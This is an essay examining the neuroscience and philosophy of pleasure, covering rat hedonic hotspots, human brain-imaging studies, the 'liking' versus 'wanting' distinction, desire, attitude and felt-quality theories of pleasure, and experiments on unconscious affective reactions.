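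The evidence is stronger for the hotspot than for the coldspot. An overall comparison of the four treatments was statistically significant in the anteromedial group but not in the anterolateral group, where only the direct comparison of DAMGO with the drug-free injection was significant. According to the paper's abstract, DAMGO also increased "disgust" reactions in the anterolateral part, but the results section shows no significant increase. Murata and Berridge tested only one dose of each drug, because repeated injections scar the tissue, and they accept that other doses might produce a different map.

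The drugs amplified the rats' reactions to sugar but did not make them lick or stick out their tongues before it arrived. This makes it unlikely that the drugs simply triggered mouth movements. It also suggests that a hotspot amplifies the pleasure of a taste rather than producing pleasure on its own.

Rats come to prefer a place where they have received opioid injections into the accumbens hotspot, but not a place where they have received them elsewhere in the medial shell. Berridge and Kringelbach treat this as independent confirmation that the hotspot is special. The injections might have been pleasant even without any taste, or might have amplified some mild pleasure the rats already felt. But returning to a place is a form of pursuit, so the preference could also reflect "wanting".

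Muscimol increases "liking" even though it inhibits neurons. Murata and Berridge suggest that this is because many neurons in the tubercle inhibit neurons elsewhere, including some in the ventral pallidum. Inhibiting the tubercle neurons would leave those other neurons freer to fire. If this is right, the tubercle increases "liking" partly through its effects on other regions.

### Do the hotspots work together?

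To see which other regions were involved, Murata and Berridge injected DAMGO or a drug-free solution into the anteromedial tubercle of 12 more rats and measured Fos in 22 regions. Fos was higher after DAMGO in the hotspots of the ventral pallidum and orbitofrontal cortex and in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons, but only the midbrain increase remained significant after correction for the number of regions tested. They found no significant increase in the accumbens hotspot. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the tubercle recruits other hotspots.

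There is much better evidence that the accumbens and the ventral pallidum work together. Berridge and Kringelbach describe experiments in which opioid stimulation of either hotspot activated the other. When researchers blocked opioid receptors in one hotspot, stimulating the other no longer increased "liking". This suggests that each hotspot needs the other to amplify pleasure.

In the same experiments, blocking opioid receptors in the ventral pallidum stopped opioid stimulation of the accumbens from increasing rats' "liking" of sugar, but the stimulation still roughly doubled the amount they ate. The accumbens can apparently increase eating by a route that bypasses the pallidum.

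These results concern increases above normal "liking". Studies of brain damage give a better idea of what normal "liking" requires. Rats with damage to the nucleus accumbens or the prefrontal cortex still react normally to sugar, although both areas contain hotspots. Berridge and Kringelbach know of only one site where damage makes rats react to sugar with disgust, the back of the ventral pallidum.

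Rats still lick at sugar when the forebrain, which includes the ventral pallidum, is disconnected, so the pallidum may not generate the pleasure of sweetness. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that it normally restrains disgust circuits elsewhere in the forebrain, and that damage to it removes that restraint. If so, a rat needs the pallidum to keep sugar from disgusting it, but not necessarily to produce pleasure.

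### Causing pleasure and encoding it

A brain site helps cause pleasure if changing what happens there changes the pleasure, and it encodes pleasure if its activity rises and falls with the pleasure. The ventral pallidum appears to do both. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* describes recordings in which neurons there fired vigorously when rats tasted sugar but not when they tasted very salty water. After a drug made the rats crave salt, the neurons responded to salty water much as they normally did to sugar.

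In people, activity in the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex, towards the front, seems to track pleasure most closely. This activity falls as someone eats their fill of a food and enjoys it less. The food is still just as sweet, so the activity cannot simply represent sweetness. Neighbouring regions seem more involved in predicting and monitoring a reward's value.

But people can lose much of this cortex and still enjoy things. In the 1950s, surgeons removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal lobe in thousands of patients, who seemed to keep most of their capacity for pleasure. A more recent patient, who had lost the orbitofrontal cortex, the front of the insula and the amygdala, told researchers, "I have a strong feeling of happiness". Some children born with almost no cortex smile and giggle when familiar adults play with them, though this does not prove they feel pleasure.

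Nobody measured the early patients' enjoyment carefully, so they may have lost more of it than their doctors noticed. Even so, these cases make it hard to argue that ordinary pleasure depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. It may amplify pleasure, or use information about pleasure for memory and decisions. Researchers cannot distinguish between these possibilities just by seeing activity there on a brain scan during pleasure.

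### Do different human pleasures share a pattern?

Eating, sex, music, art and the company of friends feel very different, but brain scans show activity in many of the same regions during all of them. Berridge and Kringelbach take this to suggest a "common currency" for pleasure. *Evaluating the Influence of Musical and Monetary Rewards on Decision Making* summarises comparisons of food, sex and money that found shared activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, ventral striatum, amygdala, front of the insula and thalamus, along with some responses specific to money. *Biological principles for music and mental health* reports that the more someone likes a piece of music, the stronger the response in their nucleus accumbens.

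This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because each point in a scan averages over many neurons. In rats, sites that increase "liking" lie next to sites that reduce it within the same structure. Two pleasures might therefore activate different neurons in the same region.

Some of the overlap may also come from anticipation. In *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, people waiting for money and for social rewards showed activity in common regions, but activity differed between the two kinds of reward when they arrived. *Domain-general neural effects of associative learning and expectations* reports that expectations have some of the same effects in the brain for painful heat as for sweet and salty tastes. A region that responds to whatever someone expects will respond to many pleasures and to pains.

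In *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain*, Kragel, Treadway and colleagues (2023) tried to get round these problems by looking for a pattern of activity across many points in the brain. They combined scans of 494 people from 28 studies. Ten used music, pictures of food, erotic pictures, signs of a coming money reward or social stimuli to produce pleasure. The other 18 used experiences that were emotionally striking but not pleasant. Kragel and colleagues used a statistical model to find the pattern that best separated pleasure, whatever its source, from everything else.

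They then tested the pattern on people whose data had not been used to build it. The pattern scored a scan taken during a pleasant drink higher than one taken during a neutral drink about 80 per cent of the time. This test had only 13 participants, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0575). By the same measure, the pattern distinguished choosing funny captions for cartoons from choosing plain descriptions about 82 per cent of the time, and this result was clearly significant.

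Drinks and jokes have little in common with each other or with the music and pictures that the researchers used to build the pattern, so this result is some of the best evidence that different human pleasures share a signal in the brain. However, Kragel and colleagues counted money cues as pleasures when they built the pattern, then used money as an example of a reward that produces little pleasure when they tested it. The pattern may therefore include some response to the prospect of reward.

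Pleasure and pain also share brain regions. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave 58 people chocolate and capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, and had them continuously rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Seven of the 48 regions examined carried information about both pleasure and pain. Using those seven regions, they built one model to predict how strong the feeling was and another to predict whether it was pleasant or unpleasant.

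The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.25 for strength but only 0.11 for good versus bad, which leaves nearly all the variation in those ratings unexplained. The two models also relied on largely different points within the regions. Much of what looks like a pleasure signal in a scan may therefore indicate that something matters, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant.

Shared and specific signals can coexist in the brain. Čeko, Kragel and colleagues (2022), in *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, scanned people during painful pressure, painful heat, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures. They found one pattern of brain activity common to all four and others specific to each type. Pleasure may work the same way, in which case a common signal would not show that all pleasures have the same mechanism.

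Researchers can use drugs to test whether a shared mechanism helps cause human pleasure. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger, 2018), the opioid blocker naloxone reduced people's pleasure in erotic pictures more than their pleasure in symbols of money. It lowered activity in several reward regions when the pictures appeared, but not while people waited for them. In a test with 19 people, naloxone also weakened the pattern that Kragel and colleagues found. But the related drug naltrexone did not change liking ratings in Korb and colleagues' experiment with chocolate milk and stroking. Opioids may matter more for some pleasures than for others, or their effect on mild pleasures may be too small to show up in ratings.

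### Three meanings of "no single substrate"

Someone who says that pleasure has no single substrate in the brain could mean any of three things:

- Pleasure depends on one network spread over several sites, much as digestion depends on several organs.
- Several mechanisms can each produce or increase pleasure independently, but they all feed into a common output.
- The mechanisms are unrelated, and people group them together only because they call all the results "pleasure".

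These claims lead to different predictions. If pleasure depends on a single network, disabling one important part should prevent stimulation of the other parts from increasing pleasure. If separate mechanisms feed a common output, disabling one mechanism should leave the others working, while damage to the output should affect every pleasure. If the mechanisms are unrelated, a person could lose one kind of pleasure and keep all the rest, and a pattern of brain activity found in one kind should not appear in another.

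*Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* draws a simpler contrast between a "bolt-on view" and a "dissimilarity view". The bolt-on view is that an experience becomes pleasant when the brain adds activity in a circuit, or set of circuits, common to all pleasures. The dissimilarity view is that no such circuits exist. According to the paper, research so far suggests that quite different pleasures involve similar brain processes. This counts against unrelated mechanisms, but the bolt-on view is compatible with either a single network or a common output.

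The evidence favours a single network behind increases in rats' "liking" of sweetness, because the accumbens and the ventral pallidum each depend on opioid activity in the other to produce them. Researchers have not shown the same dependence for every hotspot. All the hotspot experiments measure the same movements of the rat's face and paws, so different mechanisms might look alike only because they affect those movements. That worry is less serious for the accumbens and pallidum, because blocking one mechanism should not disable an unrelated one.

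The pattern of brain activity that carried over to humour makes it unlikely that the human pleasures tested have wholly unrelated mechanisms. It cannot show whether they share one network or only a common output, because it encodes pleasure but may not cause it. The drug evidence leans towards partly separate mechanisms. For example, dopamine seems to contribute to the pleasure of music, but rats can "like" sugar with almost no dopamine.

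The rat findings are most likely to apply to people for food and other simple sensory pleasures. But researchers dispute whether the rat and human circuits correspond, especially in the prefrontal cortex and insula, as Kragel and colleagues note. Their scans did not show the rat's front-to-back arrangement in the human ventral pallidum, but that structure is only about six millimetres long, so the scans may have been too coarse to detect it.

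There is no obvious way to study enjoyment of a joke in rats, and a rat's response to a minute of sugar water is a poor model for a person's gladness that a friend has recovered from an illness. The most plausible view at present is that many sensory pleasures, and probably some others such as humour, draw on a shared network, and that further mechanisms contribute to particular pleasures. There is much less evidence about whether gladness at a piece of news, or a quiet good mood that lasts all afternoon, draws on the same network.

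## Can pleasure still be defined as an experience one wants, or as an attitude?

Eating a peach, laughing at a joke and finishing a mathematical proof may share some activity in the brain, but they do not obviously share a feeling. The peach is sweet and wet, the joke brings a jolt of surprise, and the proof may bring no bodily sensation at all. It is therefore hard to say what makes them all pleasures, a difficulty philosophers call the heterogeneity problem. *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure* (Bramble, 2013) quotes a version of it from the philosopher Fred Feldman, who compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cool, invigorating pleasure of a beer on a hot day and finds nothing alike in how they feel.

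This is awkward for the felt-quality theory of pleasure, which holds that an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. Many philosophers gave that theory up and looked instead at how people respond to their experiences. Someone enjoying a peach wants to be tasting it, and someone enjoying a joke wants to be hearing it. The desire theory of pleasure holds that this wanting makes the experiences pleasures. Hedonism combined with this definition may amount to a desire theory of well-being, so evidence that wanting and enjoyment can occur separately matters to both theories of well-being.

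Another attraction of the desire theory is that it can explain why pleasure and displeasure seem to be opposites. Wanting an experience to occur is plainly the opposite of wanting it not to occur, but it is hard to see how one feeling could be the opposite of another. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, gives the example of middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, which sound different but are not opposites.

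### The desire theory stated exactly

Heathwood limits his definition to sensory pleasures, such as the warmth of the sun or the taste of a beer. He uses "desire" to mean simply favouring something, or giving it a mental "thumbs up". He starts with the rough idea that a sensation is a pleasure if the person wants to be feeling it, then refines the definition to rule out cases where this gives the wrong result.

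Someone cleaning a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because she takes it as a sign that the alcohol is working, but the sting is still painful. If pleasure is defined as an experience one wants, the desire must therefore be intrinsic, meaning that one wants the experience for its own sake.

A man longs for the taste of a sugary cereal he loved as a child. He finds a box, and the cereal tastes awful. He wanted this taste for its own sake, but only before he got it. So if pleasure is defined as a sensation one wants for its own sake, the desire must exist at the same time as the sensation.

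A person can want a sensation while having it and still get no pleasure from it. For example, a man might wish he were smelling roses without realising that he already is. Heathwood concludes that the desire must be about the very sensation the person is having, which requires the person to be directly acquainted with it. Philosophers call this a *de re* desire.

The finished definition is that a sensation occurring at a time *t* is a sensory pleasure at *t* if and only if the person feeling it desires at *t*, intrinsically and of that very sensation, that it be occurring at *t*. The person need not have wanted it beforehand, so the definition allows for pleasant surprises. She also need not want it to continue. An earlier version by the philosopher Richard Brandt required her to, but Heathwood rejects this requirement because someone can enjoy the scent of flowers while passing a garden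 and have no inclination to linger.

Heathwood's definition implies that sensations are pleasant because people want them, whereas most people would say that they want the sensations because they are pleasant. His theory can accommodate part of the ordinary view. Someone may order a beer because she expects its taste to be pleasant, which on his theory means that she expects to want the taste once she has it. But while she is drinking, the taste is pleasant because she wants it, and Heathwood accepts this as a drawback of the theory.

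### Feldman's attitudinal account

Feldman defines pleasure by a different attitude. Attitudinal pleasure is being pleased about some state of affairs, and it need not involve any bodily sensation. Heathwood, for example, is pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series, although he feels no pleasant sensations as he writes. Feldman explains sensory pleasure in terms of this attitude, so the taste of a peach is a pleasure because the person is pleased to be tasting it. The attitude differs from desire mainly in that people can be pleased only about what they believe to be the case, whereas they can want things they do not have.

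Feldman argues against the desire theory with the case of a scientist who studies dizziness by making himself dizzy. At first the scientist wants the sensation only for his research. He gradually loses interest in the research but keeps spinning because he now wants the dizziness for its own sake. Feldman thinks the scientist might still not find it pleasant.

Heathwood replies that the scientist must find the dizziness pleasant. If he favours the sensation for its own sake, he is attracted to it, which means he likes it and therefore finds it pleasant. Heathwood suggests that people resist this conclusion because they dislike dizziness themselves, just as his mother cannot imagine enjoying the vindaloo that he loves.

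L. W. Sumner put a similar case to Feldman. Someone might be pleased to have pins and needles in her legs because the sensation is interesting, without finding it pleasant. Heathwood replies, on behalf of the desire theory, that if she wants the sensation only because it is interesting, she does not want it for its own sake. This seems right about pins and needles, but it does not help with the scientist, who has no further reason for wanting to be dizzy. The scientist's case depends on whether a person can be drawn to something without liking it, and the dopamine experiments suggest that people can.

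### The argument from dissociation

Critics have used these experiments to argue against the desire theory. The argument has three premises:

- If pleasure consists in wanting the experience one is having, nobody can have the pleasure without the desire or the desire without the pleasure.
- "Liking" can occur without "wanting", and "wanting" without "liking".
- "Liking" is pleasure, and "wanting" is the desire that the theory is about.

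So pleasure does not consist in wanting an experience. The argument is valid, and desire theorists have to accept its first premise because it follows from Heathwood's "if and only if".

The evidence for the second premise is better for "wanting" without "liking" than for "liking" without "wanting". Tooming (2022), in *What does pleasure want?*, concedes that the first is the more familiar finding. For the second, he cites people with Parkinson's disease who found chocolate milk as pleasant as ever, and smokers who, after taking dopamine-blocking drugs, craved cigarettes less but liked them just as much. He admits that these studies show reduced wanting, not its complete absence, but thinks it plausible that wanting could disappear while the person still enjoyed the experience.

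Desire theorists gain little by pointing out that "wanting" was reduced rather than absent. Many of them say that desire explains both whether an experience is a pleasure and how great the pleasure is. Heathwood quotes Derek Parfit's claim that pleasures are greater the more people want them while having them. If Parfit's claim is about "wanting" in the neuroscientists' sense, then a large fall in "wanting" should make the pleasure much smaller. But rats that had lost most of their dopamine reacted to sugar at least as positively as healthy rats did.

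The third premise is the weakest. A cue or prospect typically sets off "wanting", which draws the animal towards a reward, whereas Heathwood's definition concerns a desire about a sensation the person already has. The experiments on rats without dopamine did not measure whether the rats favoured the taste of sugar once it was in their mouths. Korb and colleagues' experiment with chocolate milk has a similar limitation, because the volunteers rated how much they wanted each reward before they received it.

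The same distinction helps the desire theory explain "wanting" without "liking". Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that brain stimulation can make people want more of a feeling that gives them no pleasure. Robert Shaver, who does not hold the desire theory, replied that such people may want the stimulation and not the feeling it produces. Heath's patient B-19 may have wanted to press the button without favouring the feeling that followed. The man in the office kitchen "wants" the crisps but may hardly favour their taste once he is eating them, in which case the desire theory correctly implies that he gets little pleasure from them.

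Tooming poses a dilemma for the desire theorist. If "wanting" can be directed at feelings, the experiments count against the theory. If it cannot, the theorist has to invent a mysterious second source of motivation to explain how anyone wants a feeling. But Berridge and Robinson already recognise a second source, cognitive desire, so it is not mysterious. People can have cognitive desires about their own experiences, as they do when they pay for a massage.

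But cognitive desire does not completely solve the problem. It involves representing an outcome and expecting it to be good, which seems too much to require of a newborn that licks its lips at sugar. Heathwood wants his theory to cover animals, and argues that they have desires by pointing to a rat that runs to a trap because it wants the cheese. A rat without dopamine would not run to the trap. If it still wants the taste of sugar in its mouth, the only signs are that it licks and sticks out its tongue, which researchers count as "liking".

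A desire theorist could say that this reaction is itself a kind of favouring. The theory would then be consistent with the experiments, but its "desire" would have little to do with what moves an animal to act. It would also be hard to distinguish from the view that a pleasure is an experience the person likes. The dissociation therefore refutes a desire theory that relies on "wanting". It does not refute Heathwood's own version, but it makes that version less informative.

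An experiment could test Heathwood's version directly. Researchers could lower people's dopamine, give them something sweet and ask, while they are still tasting it, how pleasant it is and whether they would rather be tasting it at that moment than not. If people still found the taste very pleasant but had no preference for tasting it, even other things being equal, that would be strong evidence against the definition.

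### Enjoying something without wanting more of it

Tooming's broader objection is to the assumption that a pleasant experience, by its nature, motivates a person to continue it. Brandt built this assumption into his definition. In *Loopy Regulations*, Barlassina and Hayward (2019) give the example of morning coffee, where the pleasure of one sip motivates the next. They hold that a pleasant experience contains something like a command to get more of that experience.

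Defenders of the assumption can explain why people stop eating when they are full by saying that the motivation to continue was present but something else outweighed it. Tooming therefore looks for pleasures where there is no reason to suppose that this motivation was present at all.

Pleasure often turns people's attention to other things. In one study, people who had watched pleasant film clips listed more things they would like to do than people who had watched neutral or unpleasant ones. In another, people in a good mood tried a wider range of crackers and snacks. Someone at a food tasting may enjoy the seafood and move on to the cheese because she is enjoying herself. This suggests that people can enjoy an experience without wanting it to continue, but she could also have wanted to keep tasting the seafood and been more curious about the cheese.

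Relief is a better example. The pleasure of a sneeze comes from the end of an irritation and fades almost at once. A motivation to prolong it would nearly always fail, and would interfere with getting rid of the irritation. Similarly, someone enjoying the first line of a song wants to hear the second rather than stay with the first. Tooming adds that enjoying a song as a whole includes its coming to an end, so wanting the experience to go on indefinitely would be wanting a different experience.

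These examples are convincing against Brandt's definition and against Barlassina and Hayward's account of pleasure as a command for more. They do not refute Heathwood's definition, as Tooming partly recognises. Tooming finds it plausible that wanting to be in a state involves wanting to remain in it, but grants that Heathwood might deny this. Heathwood has good reason to deny it, because a listener can favour hearing a chord now without wanting it to last longer.

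In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarizes part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers makes two related objections to defining pleasure as an experience one wants. He doubts that people can desire what they know they already have, because desires are about the future, the past or what might have been, whereas enjoyment is of the present. He also says that a person who takes pleasure in completing a burdensome task rarely wants the pleasure to continue or wants another task like it.

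Finishing the task is a counterexample to Brandt but not to Heathwood, for the same reason as the song. Heathwood answers the first objection with the example of a man whose dirty car is standing in the rain. A neighbour assumes he would prefer it in the garage, but the man is hoping for a free wash and says he wants the car right where it is. This makes sense, so people can want what they already have. Heathwood adds that even if "want" were the wrong word, there would still be an attitude of favouring that the theory could use.

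That reply succeeds, but it raises the difficulty about rats again. Wanting the car to stay outside can guide the man's behaviour, for example by stopping him from moving it, but favouring a taste while tasting it may not guide any behaviour. Carruthers could say that this favouring is the same thing as the enjoyment. He goes further and explains desire in terms of pleasure, which is the reverse of Heathwood's account.

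### Can the same experience be pleasant for one person and miserable for another?

The argument from dissociation does less damage to Feldman's account, since being pleased that something is so is not the same as wanting it. A creature that could enjoy sugar without being able to have attitudes towards states of affairs would be a problem for the account. Newborn babies may be such creatures, though a positive facial reaction does not prove that they enjoy anything. Moods are also a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in many pleasant moods and meditative states could not report any particular object that they are pleased about. Feldman would have to identify an object or deny that such a mood is a pleasure in his sense.

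Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, raise a problem for both desire theorists and Feldman. In their example, Bob loses his job, gets soaked in freezing rain, breaks his toe, is left by his girlfriend and cries himself to sleep. Twin Bob has exactly the same conscious experience all day, including every self-belittling thought. If pleasure depends on an attitude, and the attitude need not make any difference to how things feel, then Twin Bob could favour every one of these experiences and have a wonderful day. Pallies and Dietz say they cannot make sense of this.

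Attitude theorists could avoid the result by holding that the attitude always comes with a characteristic feeling, so that Twin Bob's day would have to feel different from Bob's. But then the peach, the joke and the proof would all involve that feeling, and attitude theorists would lose their main objection to felt-quality theories, which is that pleasures have no feeling in common.

Differences in taste do not show that Twin Bob is possible. Heathwood enjoys the vindaloo that his mother finds painful, but this example requires only that the burning sensation is similar for both of them. Their whole experience of eating the curry probably differs. The case of Twin Bob is therefore a real difficulty for Heathwood and Feldman, although it relies on a judgement about what is possible that no experiment could confirm.

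### Felt-quality theories

If the attitude theorists' main objection is weaker than it looked, the felt-quality theory is worth reconsidering. In *The feels good theory of pleasure*, Smuts (2011) argues that the experiences people call pleasures share the obvious feature of feeling good. Bramble holds that every pleasant experience contains the same distinctive feeling, the feeling of pleasure itself.

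Emotion Researcher's *Valence* repeats a joke about Bramble's view, that anyone who gets the same pleasure from smelling flowers as from an orgasm should say where they buy their flowers. The joke is a little unfair, because two experiences can share an ingredient and still differ in everything else, including how much of that ingredient they contain.

Roger Crisp, another felt-quality theorist, compares pleasantness to colour. Red and blue have no shade in common, but experiences of both are experiences of colour, and very different pleasures may likewise all be experiences of feeling good. Bramble objects that experiences of red and blue share only the fact that they are visual. Pleasures do not all belong to one sense, so the comparison does not explain what they share. Bramble therefore still needs a feeling that people can find in all their pleasures, which Sidgwick looked for and did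 not find.

Failing to find a quality common to all pleasures doesn't prove that there is none, because people are often poor judges of their own experience. *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural‐Kind Approach to Pleasure* (2023) criticises the whole debate for relying on introspection. Bramble thinks that people can even be unaware of pleasant and unpleasant experiences while having them. He uses this to argue against attitude theories, since nobody can want an experience they are entirely unaware of. Labukt (2012) finds no clear evidence, from introspection or from science, that pleasures lack a common quality. If they do lack one, he proposes that there are several pleasant qualities instead.

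Evidence that different pleasures have separate mechanisms, with no common output, would count strongly against Bramble's view. The pattern of brain activity that Kragel and colleagues found across several kinds of pleasure slightly supports his view, but a shared signal need not be a shared feeling, and it might not be conscious. Labukt's proposal could still be true if the mechanisms were separate, but he would then have to explain what makes each of the several qualities pleasant, which is a new form of the heterogeneity problem.

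"Liking" without "wanting" is compatible with the idea that pleasure is a feeling, but it challenges the further idea, which Carruthers attributes to Smuts, that the feeling attracts people by its very nature. If a taste can feel just as good to someone with no inclination to pursue it, its power to attract must depend on something besides how it feels.

The opposition between pleasure and displeasure is also less of a problem for felt-quality theories than Heathwood's piano and banjo example suggests. Carruthers (2023) reports in *On Valence* that the brain processes good and bad feeling in largely distinct networks, and infers that they do not lie on a single scale with a midpoint. People can still weigh one against the other. If he is right, pleasure and displeasure may be opposites only in what they do, as praise and blame are, and felt-quality theories need not claim that one sensation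 is the opposite of another.

### Pleasure as a way of representing things as good

Carruthers accepts that conscious pleasure has a feel, but denies that the feel makes it pleasure. On his view, pleasure represents things as good, roughly as vision represents them as coloured. Carruthers (2024), describing his book *Human Motives*, gives the example of a ripe strawberry. The pleasure in its taste presents the strawberry as good to some degree, which makes eating more of it seem worthwhile. This requires no concept of goodness, so babies and animals can have such pleasures too.

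The goodness here is adaptive value, the contribution that things of that kind have tended to make to survival and reproduction. Food naturally has this value for a hungry animal. Other things acquire value through learning, and Carruthers includes a person's goals among them, so reaching a goal is pleasant. His answer to the heterogeneity problem is that the pleasures of the peach and the proof need not feel alike, because the brain registers something as good in each case. His account also explains why someone can enjoy finishing a job that she never wants to do again.

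Carruthers's main evidence is the role of pleasure in learning and choice. In learning, pleasure that is greater or less than expected produces the prediction errors that update stored values. When people choose between future options, they imagine each one and respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. Scientists describe all of this in terms of values, so he sees no need to add a command for more of the experience. Also, if displeasure were a command to have less of an experience, people should look away from a horrible road accident, but it holds their attention. Their interest is easier to understand if displeasure represents the accident as bad, since it is useful to know about bad things.

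On this account pleasure affects action only indirectly, through choices and attention, so one would expect to find "liking" without "wanting". But Carruthers overstates the separation when he says that the brain realises pleasure and motivation in non-overlapping networks. He locates pleasure partly in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The accumbens contains a hedonic hotspot, but extra dopamine there also increases "wanting". The drug experiments indicate that the two functions can have different mechanisms within this one structure.

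Moods are a problem for Carruthers, as they are for Feldman. Carruthers replies that depression is about the world in general. A depressed person looks at a blue sky or a bank of bright flowers and feels nothing. A cheerful person might likewise find everything slightly better than usual. This is plausible for some moods, but it is less clear that the contentment of an afternoon spent half asleep represents anything as good.

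Carruthers can also explain why an opioid injection into a hotspot makes rats "like" sugar more without making the sugar more nutritious. If pleasure is a representation, it can be mistaken, and the drug may simply make sugar seem better than it is. To produce evidence against him, researchers would need to find a pleasure that did not function as a sign of value at all. For example, a drug might make people enjoy a drink far more without making them more inclined to choose it again or better disposed towards it, even though their learning and decisions were otherwise normal.

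## Can there be liking that nobody feels, and would it have value?

Researchers call a positive reaction to a taste "liking" whether or not the animal feels any pleasure. This definition leaves open whether "liking" ever occurs without a feeling. Studies of rats cannot settle the question because rats cannot report what they feel. Better evidence would come from a person who reacted positively to something and, when asked at the time, reported no pleasure.

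### Faces flashed too briefly to see

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, looked for such reactions in 39 students. The students first rated their thirst, then judged whether faces on a computer screen were male or female. Just before each visible face, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds. In the first block of eight trials, these hidden faces were all neutral. In the second block, they were all happy, all neutral or all angry, depending on the group.

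After each block, the students poured themselves a lemon-lime drink and drank as much as they wanted. Some rated their mood and arousal before the drink and others after it. In a later test, they did no better than chance at picking out the hidden faces.

The hidden faces had a large effect on thirsty students. Winkielman and colleagues estimated the following amounts for students one standard deviation thirstier than average, adjusting for how much they poured and drank after the first block.

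| Hidden faces | Poured (ml) | Drank (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 | 12 |
| Neutral | 58 | 29 |
| Happy | 79 | 46 |

The faces had no reliable effect on students who were not thirsty and did not change anyone's reported mood. Thirsty students gave slightly higher mood ratings after angry faces, but the difference was not significant.

In a second experiment, 29 students took a single sip and rated the drink. Thirsty students who rated it immediately would pay about 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Thirsty students also wanted about half a cup more after happy faces and only a sip or two after angry ones. A questionnaire about 20 feelings, such as "excited" and "irritable", again showed no change in mood. The effect on price disappeared among students who filled in this questionnaire before rating the drink.

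These were small experiments, and the effect was fragile. In both, Winkielman and colleagues ran a further block in which they swapped happy faces for angry ones or the reverse, and the swap had no significant effect. Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, tested 50 students and again found that they drank more after happy faces than after angry ones. Some students saw the faces for 10 milliseconds and others for a clearly visible 200 milliseconds. The effect did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither group reported a change in mood. Winkielman and Gogolushko call the conclusion that the faces produced no feeling "very tentative", because establishing it would take a much larger sample.

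Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, describe effects of this kind as unconscious "liking". But the 2005 experiments found no change in how delicious the students thought the drink was. Pouring, drinking, paying and asking for more are all forms of pursuit, so the results fit "wanting" at least as well as "liking". One could reply that the students unconsciously "liked" the faces and that this drew them more strongly to the drink, and Winkielman and colleagues' own explanation is similar. On this account, though, they inferred the "liking" from its supposed effect on pursuit and did not measure it directly.

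### Drug doses that users called placebo

Marian Fischman let cocaine users press either of two buttons to receive an injection into a vein. On one day, one button delivered a very low dose of cocaine and the other delivered only saline. As Robinson and Berridge describe it, the low dose produced no feelings of pleasure or arousal and no detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said both buttons gave placebo and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

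Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, studied five volunteers who had injected heroin in the past. They had to press a lever 3,000 times to earn one injection into a muscle, and each dose was available once every weekday for a week. The volunteers did not keep working for placebo, but four of the five kept working for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, although they described its effects no differently from those of placebo. Doses of 7.5 and 15 milligrams had inconsistent effects on their reports. They reported liking the drug and identified it as "dope" only at 30 milligrams.

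Both experiments show that people can pursue a drug without reporting any pleasure from it. They do not show unfelt "liking", because neither measured any sign of "liking" other than the button pressing. A drug might make people keep pressing a button by increasing "wanting", or by training a habit, without causing any positive reaction when they receive it. Robinson and Berridge cite both experiments as evidence of "wanting" without conscious desire.

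The cocaine experiment supports that conclusion better than the morphine one. Fischman's users had no conscious preference for the button they were choosing, whereas someone who presses a lever 3,000 times for morphine may be consciously hoping to get it. Lamb and colleagues' measures, such as drug liking and identification, do not rule this out, because they concern the drug's effects and not how much the volunteers wanted it.

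### Taste reactions without a forebrain

Facial reactions to taste are a more direct measure of "liking", and they require little of the brain. In the 1970s, Jacob Steiner tested newborns with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain never develops. They made much the same faces at sweet and bitter tastes as other newborns do. Decerebrate rats, whose forebrains have been disconnected, also keep their usual reactions to sugar and quinine.

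If feelings depend on the forebrain, nobody feels anything in these cases. But scientists disagree about what feelings depend on. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* (Zhang and Winkielman, 2026) cites Joseph LeDoux as defending the view that emotional experience depends on networks in the cortex, and Jaak Panksepp as opposing it. If Panksepp is right, a baby without a cortex might enjoy sugar.

None of these experiments found a direct sign of "liking" in someone who reported feeling nothing. The babies and rats showed such signs but cannot report whether they feel anything. The students and drug users could report their feelings, but the experimenters mainly measured their pursuit of rewards.

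Zhang and Winkielman review some studies that come closer. People's facial muscles responded to briefly shown faces, although they could not detect these responses as feelings. But people tend to imitate the faces they see, and Hess and Blairy found that the strength of this imitation was unrelated to how cheerful people felt. So a slight smile in response to a smiling face is not clearly a sign of "liking".

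### Weak feelings, unnoticed feelings and reflexes

The reports may be missing because people had weak feelings and did not mention them. A former heroin user who expects a rush might feel slightly more at ease after a small dose and still report feeling nothing. Winkielman and colleagues accept that they may have missed a change in mood, but they argue that a reaction strong enough to change how much people drank should have been strong enough to notice. This argument is not conclusive, because they also think thirst amplifies the effect of the faces, so even a weak reaction could have a large effect on a thirsty person.

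People may also have feelings that they do not notice. The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that people are often ignorant of their own moods, especially diffuse ones such as mild anxiety. A woman might realise only when her fridge stops humming that the noise had been irritating her. The students might likewise have felt slightly better after the happy faces but been too busy judging whether faces were male or female to notice.

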